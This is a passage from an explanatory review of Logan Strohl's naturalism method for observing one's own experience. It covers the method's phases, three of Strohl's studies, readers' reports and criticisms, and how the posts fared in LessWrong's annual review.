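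Strohl adds that the evidence is "small and heavily biased" towards people who want to study naturalism with Strohl, and advises anyone who finds things getting worse to stop. The caveat matters because Strohl also reports that the game leads people to seek out the experience, which is what the worried person fears. The tally can't show whether the game is making things worse, since a rising score may mean more anger, better noticing, or a looser idea of what counts as anger. A reader who wanted to study their own unhelpful reactions to annoyance felt a "creeping dread" at the thought of seeking it out, though they found Strohl's answer reasonable.

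### Building a toy

Daily life is often a bad place to observe. The experience may come when the person can't pause, or when so much is at stake that they have no attention to spare. They can then build a toy, a low-stakes situation under their control that reliably produces the experience. Strohl designs one by asking five questions:

1. What experience do I want to cause?
2. What situation would definitely cause it?
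3. If too much is at stake there, what would cause something similar with less at stake?
4. How could I easily start or stop it?
5. How could I make more room for reflection and curiosity?

Some toys need little design. While studying self-control, Strohl noticed a habit of "holding myself in" during a friend's long explanations, not interrupting or asking questions. The two agreed that Strohl could say "pause" at any point and the friend would wait for "resume". The explanations already produced the experience reliably, and the agreement made it safe to stop and observe it. For a study of failure, Strohl downloaded and played an unfamiliar strategy game, since losing a phone game does no harm.

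A toy can also weaken the experience it is meant to produce. Strohl held back partly to avoid getting in the friend's way, so the friend's permission to interrupt gave Strohl less reason to hold back. Strohl's experience during an explanation that could be paused may therefore differ from what happens in an ordinary one. Strohl's recommendation to collect most data in daily life guards against this.

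Strohl suggests staying in the collection phase until the daily tallies level off and the predictions stop changing much, which can take a week to a few months. Many successful studies end there, because seeing the subject clearly made the original problem go away.

### Experimenting last, or not at all

A person goes on to the fourth phase, experimentation, if they can observe their subject well but are still curious about how to act. Until then, they have tried not to interfere. Strohl puts experiments last because a person who begins by changing things does not yet know which moments matter. Starting with changes is fine for a small problem, but riskier when a problem has resisted many attempts or when an uninformed change could do damage.

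Strohl distinguishes three reasons to experiment. One is to fix a problem, as when the picture on Strohl's childhood television cut out and the family hit the set, moved the aerial and stood in different parts of the room. Scientists experiment to improve their models, usually by trying to disconfirm a hypothesis. In naturalism, the purpose is to "create space for alternative action", which means breaking an automatic response so that the person can choose what to do. For example, someone who thinks a teacup is empty will not think of drinking from it, and may still not drink after seeing the tea because they are used to acting as if the cup were empty.

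To experiment, the person imagines the moment just before the experience and asks what they do by default, in mind and body. They think of something harmless to do instead, even if it wouldn't improve anything. They try it, take a snapshot of what follows, then try something else.

Strohl's example is a tendency to agree to proposals when overwhelmed. Strohl had learned to notice a feeling of drifting just before saying yes, and before that a sort of mental flailing and a roar like white noise. Alternatives included saying "Beep!", doing a handstand, finding three blue things and reciting a poem. Strohl chose to ask for a minute to think, because gaining time is important in social situations, and then to count fingers. Counting fingers is possible almost anywhere and probably feels very unlike flailing.

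Strohl also notes that tapping the leg is not part of the default sequence, and that it already makes the person aware when they would otherwise drift. By this account, the experiments extend what the person has been doing since the second phase. The earlier phases were therefore never purely hands-off, and a practised observer is no longer watching what happens by default.

A commenter called Dagon objected to Strohl's claim that people ordinarily begin solving a problem by experimenting. "Observation is where everybody starts," Dagon wrote, adding that Strohl seemed to be arguing against a straw man. Dagon also said that experiments are valuable because they create unusual or simple conditions in which one can see what causes what. Raemon answered that people do observe first, but often do it once and badly, form a stereotype, and then keep noticing the stereotype. Strohl agreed, and said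 the post was a how-to for people who already wanted to learn the method, not an argument against anything. Strohl compared it to a book on tending a vegetable patch, which does not have to prove that its kind of gardening is best. The post described the other two kinds of experiment only so that practitioners could avoid slipping into them. Dagon apologised for treating the post as a comparison with empirical methods, but still could not find anything in the series coherent enough to deserve its own name.

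Strohl's reply fairly describes the post's purpose, but even a gardening book makes claims about what plants need. Strohl says that people whose models are "not even wrong" have work to do before, or at least alongside, scientific experiments, and that naturalism formalises that work. These claims need support whether or not Strohl thinks other methods are worse. Dagon's point about causes also stands. If Strohl asks for a minute, counts fingers and then says no, either the pause or the counting may have made the difference. That matters less to someone who only wants to break a habit than to someone who wants to explain it.

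Strohl has never deliberately ended this phase, which fades as the new responses become automatic. Strohl counts a study as complete when the person keeps learning about the subject through their new habits. They can check this by looking back over six months and asking whether they have learned a lot without trying.

### What continues throughout

People seldom go through the phases in order. Strohl returns to the search for a fulcrum experience at least once in every study. The first time they go back, many people feel that they are losing ground, Strohl says, but they tend to move through the phases faster each time. *Three Iterative Processes* (Strohl, 2023) describes three processes that also repeat throughout. One is the POU loop. Another is story revision, in which the person asks what they now think is going on, often about twice a month. They then pick out assumptions they could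 check by observation and investigate whichever one makes them most curious or would best help them understand the whole.

Strohl gives eight dated stories from one study of learning. On 15 September, Strohl thought that focusing on mistakes would speed up learning. By 28 September the story was "I care a lot about exerting control over myself", and by 22 November Strohl had linked "trying really hard" to a fear that things would fall apart if Strohl let go. The subject had changed from a learning strategy to a fear, and Strohl adjusted the study each time the story changed. The list shows how Strohl's view changed, but not whether the later stories were truer. The last story is very close to one from 17 October.

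Strohl calls the remaining process "breathing", which means regularly switching between opposite perspectives. The phases already involve some of this switching, since the search for an experience is broad, the snapshots are narrow and collection is broad again. When a student is stuck, Strohl looks for a perspective the student has held too long and suggests temporarily moving toward its opposite.

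In *Support Structures for Naturalist Study*, Strohl recommends five practices for keeping a long study going, of which only field work and undirected time are essential. Field work means observing during ordinary life, with a plan for what to notice. Undirected time lets the mind wander, such as on a commute without a podcast. Strohl thinks it is essential because learning to perceive differently depends on background processing. One reader doubted that this dependence holds for everyone, since they hardly ever had useful thoughts in the shower or made faster progress after a break. They wondered, though, whether their mind wandered so often that they were already doing the equivalent. Strohl advises anyone who reacts to undirected time with panic, and not just boredom, to find another approach.

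The optional practices are field notes, lab work (which includes toys) and analysis, which means reviewing what one has noticed. Strohl reviews each day in the evening, before sorting it in memory, and writes down anything that might bear on the subject. After a few weeks, the notes often contain a kind of information Strohl had always thrown away, sometimes enough to suggest a new hypothesis. People who dislike working alone can exchange notes with a partner, but Strohl warns them against promising to share everything, because the promise may lead them to filter what they observe. Strohl suggests that beginners just take quiet walks and tap when they notice something relevant, adding other practices only when they want to.

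## Completed studies and what readers reported

Strohl has written up three studies at length, and only the shortest went straight through the phases without getting stuck.

### Fabricated options

Strohl announced *Investigating Fabrication* in a blog post on 12 November 2021 and republished it on LessWrong in May 2023, near the end of the how-to series. The study began with an essay by Duncan Sabien on "fabricated options", choices that seem available only because someone has imagined them. Strohl understood the idea but did not know when to suspect that an option was fabricated, how to check, or how to stop inventing such options. The starting story was that something like this sometimes happened in Strohl's mind, and that Strohl understood it poorly. The study lasted a week or two, and Strohl did not count it as a full study.

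Right after reading the essay, Strohl searched recent memories for fabricated options and looked at what came before them. Strohl had seen an unacceptable downside in one option, then in the other, then considered the first again. Strohl called the feeling "trying to squirm out from under the problem". After a few rounds, Strohl felt a flash of exasperation, then thought of a plan that combined the good parts of both options without the bad. To Strohl, the relief felt like a dungeon wall falling away to reveal a sunny meadow.

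Strohl also bought a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that responds to tilting in surprising ways, and tried to imagine one that behaved like an ordinary object. This felt easy, but Strohl then noticed imagining only a blurry disc and some pressure on a finger, and calling them a gyroscope. Imagination starts from a person's expectations, so it can show that two of them conflict but can't test one alone. A real gyroscope doesn't behave the way someone wrongly expects it to, and Strohl came to treat the lack of any such resistance as a sign of fabrication.

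Strohl then watched for fabrication in daily life, snapping fingers at anything that seemed related. The fulcrum soon changed from squirming to a slip or stumble between one part of what Strohl was imagining and the next. One night Strohl wanted to stay up late and also wake refreshed, and pictured six extra hours before 23:00, with the clock running from 22:59 to 22:60 and on to 22:419. Strohl then wondered about other people and supposed they might all be asleep, but knew many were still awake. The next answer was a "time bubble", which made the worry fade although Strohl had no idea what that would be. Another time, Strohl imagined the calories leaking out of a broken cookie as little golden musical notes.

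The snapshot of the word "just" comes from a trip to an appointment in San Francisco. The streets were loud, Strohl was overwhelmed, and the thought "I'll just be fine" began to form. Strohl stopped to examine it and realized that getting through the appointment was possible but would be exhausting. Strohl went ahead anyway, and thought the exhaustion would have been worse without expecting it.

Strohl has given two accounts of what prompted this snapshot. In *Investigating Fabrication*, it was a feeling like tripping over uneven flagstones, and the word "just" did not stand out. In the how-to series, Strohl was already interested in "just" and noticed something that seemed related to it. Strohl admits to simplifying the how-to examples, and the accounts may both be partly true. But the method depends on learning what makes a person notice something, and in this case that is unclear even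 though Strohl made notes the same day.

Strohl concluded that fabrication is a response to feeling trapped. The best remedy would probably be to make more room, for example by taking three breaths, asking for help or doing one fewer thing at a time. Strohl called part of this a "pretty confident guess", but the evidence is weak. Strohl found at least one of the cases by searching for a prolonged squirming feeling, so squirming beforehand was to be expected. That kind of search would miss fabrications that happen when someone is comfortable, and the cookie case may be one.

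One commenter pointed out that it is often sensible to begin by looking for an option that combines the good parts of two others without the bad. This becomes a problem when a person feels they already have such an option and stops looking. Strohl's test for a fabricated option is to imagine it slowly and in detail. The option is probably fabricated if there are many blanks and they fill in effortlessly, and more likely to be real if the person wants to look things up.

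### Hugging the query

*The Sense Of Physical Necessity*, an eight-part series from February and March 2024, describes a study that went badly for a long time. The study started from an Eliezer Yudkowsky essay that advises people to "hug the query", or stay close to the evidence that bears most directly on a question. For example, someone who can follow the Wright brothers' calculations should not change their mind about whether the plane will fly because Lord Kelvin, an eminent physicist, says it won't. Strohl's story was "I leave behind distraction when I look toward what is crucial", and the quest was to find out what is going on with distraction.

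Strohl watched for distraction for about two weeks, partly while solving a physics puzzle, but usually couldn't tell whether a given moment counted as distraction. Strohl then tried the opposite, concentration. Strohl's eyes stayed on a candle flame for an hour, but attention still wandered. Forcing other thoughts out felt like holding a beach ball underwater, and relaxing towards the flame worked better. Reading a mathematics textbook for an hour was often a strain. The next day Strohl disliked one of the book's definitions and spent the whole hour working out a better one, completely absorbed. Strohl found that concentration could be painful, wonderful, hard to start or hard to stop, but couldn't tell whether any of this mattered.

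Strohl later judged that the switch to concentration had been too mechanical. Strohl had switched partly under pressure to do something readers could follow, since Strohl planned to publish the study. Part of Strohl also wanted to list some questions, practise on them and post something short. Strohl thought this part was basically right about Yudkowsky's skill being simple, but distrusted its desperation to be finished. After a third attempt, on "crucialness", Strohl gave up in despair, and the series has a very short instalment here called "Mud and Despair". Strohl then started again with "closeness to the issue" and found the fulcrum, a cluster of sensations that Strohl named "chest luster".

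Strohl explains the detour with newts. Suppose a naturalist who has never heard of newts can tell that something is eating the local worms. A map marks a likely pond, so the naturalist wades in. The mark is only a concept, and wet legs show only that the naturalist has reached the pond. The fulcrum experience is the pattern of spots on a newt's skin. In the same way, the concept of distraction could lead Strohl to experiences of distraction, but the important experience was a different one that might be found nearby. Strohl says the how-to series failed to make these distinctions clear.

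Strohl counts every loop of the study as a success, because each one taught Strohl to perceive attention in more detail. Even if so, the later loops might have gone just as well without the earlier ones.

Strohl concluded that Yudkowsky's essay was written on the assumption that readers can already sense how close they are to an issue, a sense Strohl had not been aware of. Strohl thinks a person should stay close to whatever physically determines the answer and to the reason they care about it. Strohl's example is seeing a cat knock a glass off a shelf and feeling that the water is bound to land on the keyboard. Strohl thinks people who are aware of this feeling no longer need to guard against distraction.

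Strohl's gyroscope example suggests a problem with staying close to one's sense of necessity. Someone tilting an imaginary gyroscope can feel sure how it will move and be wrong. The feeling that something must happen may come from understanding how it works, or only from being used to similar things. In the Wright brothers example, the person can check the feeling by following the equations. Without such a check, staying close to the feeling could make a mistake harder to correct. Strohl introduced these ideas as "still under construction".

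### Four days of dancing

*Spaciousness In Partner Dance* (November 2023) describes Strohl's shortest study, which took place at a four-day retreat for zouk, a Brazilian partner dance. The study began because Strohl was dissatisfied when leading, feeling rushed by the beat and stringing familiar moves together with no time to respond to the music. On the first night Strohl danced frantically and left after two dances, but noticed the rushed feeling as it happened. A class on very small movements the next day produced almost the opposite feeling, and Strohl noted that "the future isn't involved in this".

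From then on, Strohl also watched for time pressure off the dance floor, such as when dinner was scheduled but Strohl wanted to be alone. On the last day, the students in one class spent five songs just hugging one another, and nobody raised a hand when the instructor asked who had been bored. Strohl had been making big, flashy moves partly out of fear of boring a partner. That night, whenever the pressure began, Strohl tried something else, such as standing almost still, and truly enjoyed leading for the first time.

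Strohl isn't clear on exactly what changed and thinks this is fine, because the dissatisfaction is gone. An early talk on the method was titled "How To Solve Your Problem Without Ever Knowing What the Problem Is". Strohl gave the study a B-minus as a demonstration. It was short and orderly, but so much of the work happened automatically that Strohl found the write-up superficial.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the method, because Strohl spent those days in classes with famous teachers. When the music was too fast on Saturday, Strohl's own instructor explained and demonstrated how to dance slowly to it. That advice addressed the problem directly, and a dancer who had never heard of naturalism might have gone home just as happy. The method may still have helped Strohl recognise which lessons mattered.

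### Readers who tried parts of it

Most of the reports from other people concern one exercise or idea rather than a whole study. One person wrote down their reactions while rereading *Investigating Fabrication* in 2023, having commented on it two years earlier and then forgotten reading it. They had been putting off a daily exercise, and when they thought of it they noticed a moment of discomfort, then relief, as if someone had removed the downside of skipping it. They doubted they would have spotted this if the essay had not primed them. As more examples came up, they wondered whether it was a placebo effect. They ended with "Maybe I imagined the thing," and then did the exercise.

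The placebo worry applies to every report of this kind, because an essay that describes a feeling vividly will lead some readers to find it in themselves whether or not it was there before. A second commenter worked with the idea for a day and thought it was the key to their self-deception, then noticed that they were imagining all the benefits without doing any of the work.

The reader who struggled for days to take a snapshot was still stuck when they wrote. Another commenter suggested a different exercise, which focuses more on the concepts that stand out at a given moment than on raw sensations. The reader who recognised the stages of noticing had already been practising something similar to avoid getting locked into being a "polite conversation bot". Their experience gives some independent support to Strohl's description of the stages, but less to the techniques, since they were only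 planning to try a marking gesture, a tally and perhaps some toys.

About two dozen people took Strohl's nature-study course online in May and June 2021. Strohl suspected that anyone who completed it could then study their own mind without further guidance, and found the early feedback promising but wanted more data. In *Getting Started With Naturalism*, Strohl quotes a student who felt they had new skills and could construct their own exercises. The comment is encouraging, but it is one student's impression at the end of a course, and the teacher chose which student to quote.

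Strohl also recommends Nora Ammann's "Maps of Maps, and Empty Expectations" as a partial demonstration. Ammann had given feedback on Strohl's first essay before it came out.

### Readers who could not follow it

Some readers struggled with the posts. Under the essay on fulcrum experiences, a commenter called shminux asked whether anyone else had "earnestly tried" to make sense of them and found only "I pay attention and notice things". shminux had read both series and had liked Strohl's earlier writing on noticing. Another commenter, spxtr, found the posts odd and sometimes off-putting. At first spxtr blamed a lack of concrete examples, but came to suspect that their own way of understanding the mind was dramatically different from Strohl's.

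Strohl replies that people can redirect their attention but hardly increase it, based on a conjecture called "Conservation of Attention". In its careful version, the body regulates the resources it devotes to attention as part of managing its resources overall, though starvation probably lowers the amount and caffeine may raise it. Strohl thinks many people who take up mindfulness mistake a shift of attention for an increase, and so never learn to direct it strategically.

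Strohl offers no measurements to support the conjecture, but the defence of the method does not depend on it. Even if people could pay more attention overall, they would still have to decide where to direct it. The reply did not help shminux much, because shminux had already understood that the method is about attending to particular things. Shminux wanted to learn how to find them, mostly for research, where there seemed to be "unnoticed gems hiding in plain sight".

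Raemon had talked to a couple of people who gave up on Strohl's writing. In the comments on *Naturalist Collection*, Raemon guessed that accurate descriptions disorient people who have made up much of what they think they experience, but worried that this guess might be uncharitable. Strohl added that the same quality makes the writing especially valuable to the people who like it, and hoped one day to reach those whose reaction is "wtf is this weird poetry".

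The guess may be right about some readers, but it is too convenient as a general explanation. A reader who doesn't recognise a description may be out of touch with their own experience, or may have a different experience, or the description may be bad. And shminux complained about not being able to find a usable procedure, not about any particular description.

### Can people describe their own experience?

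Research on experience partly supports Raemon's guess. In Russell Hurlburt's method, a beeper sounds at random times, people note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later questions them closely about it. Hurlburt finds that people are often wrong about what their experience is generally like, but thinks they can learn to describe single moments well. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people also make large mistakes about what they are experiencing right now. They once interviewed a volunteer together and still disagreed about how far to believe her. Neither of them tested Strohl's method.

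The comparison points to a weakness in Strohl's snapshots. Hurlburt's beeper goes off regardless of what the person expects to find, but Strohl's practitioner usually takes a snapshot when an experience seems to match a guess, so the collection tends to confirm the guess. The practitioner also usually has no interviewer to ask what they mean by "reaching" or "luster". Strohl's random reminders come closer to Hurlburt's procedure, but the practitioner still looks for whatever most resembles the chosen experience. The reports are therefore better evidence of what people did, such as finishing a postponed exercise or enjoying a dance, than of what a feeling consists of or what causes it.

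### Reviews and later use

LessWrong's members review each year's posts and vote on which were best. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, 408 people voted and 662 posts received nominations. *Getting Started With Naturalism* came 78th and *Spaciousness In Partner Dance* 188th, both outside the fifty that the site displays as the best of the year.

The reviewer of *Getting Started With Naturalism* gave it a tentative +9 and thought Strohl had written down an art that few others discuss. They had attended a short workshop of Strohl's but had read only parts of the series. The reviewer of the dance essay found it "incredibly useful" for understanding Strohl's work and called that work original research, but did not mention trying the method.

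The first essay, from 2021, had a similar reception. Raemon chose it as one of the posts that LessWrong's staff recommend to all readers, but said they had not yet tried the skill and expected to learn from it because of Strohl's earlier writing. Another reader who admired the essay had not applied it yet either. Strohl wrote the most critical review of the essay.

The method barely appears on LessWrong after 2024. In October 2025, a commenter linked to *Investigating Fabrication* in a discussion of bad arguments. The only post on LessWrong's naturalism page by anyone other than Strohl is a January 2025 essay on machine consciousness, which seems to be there because of the philosophical meaning of "naturalism".
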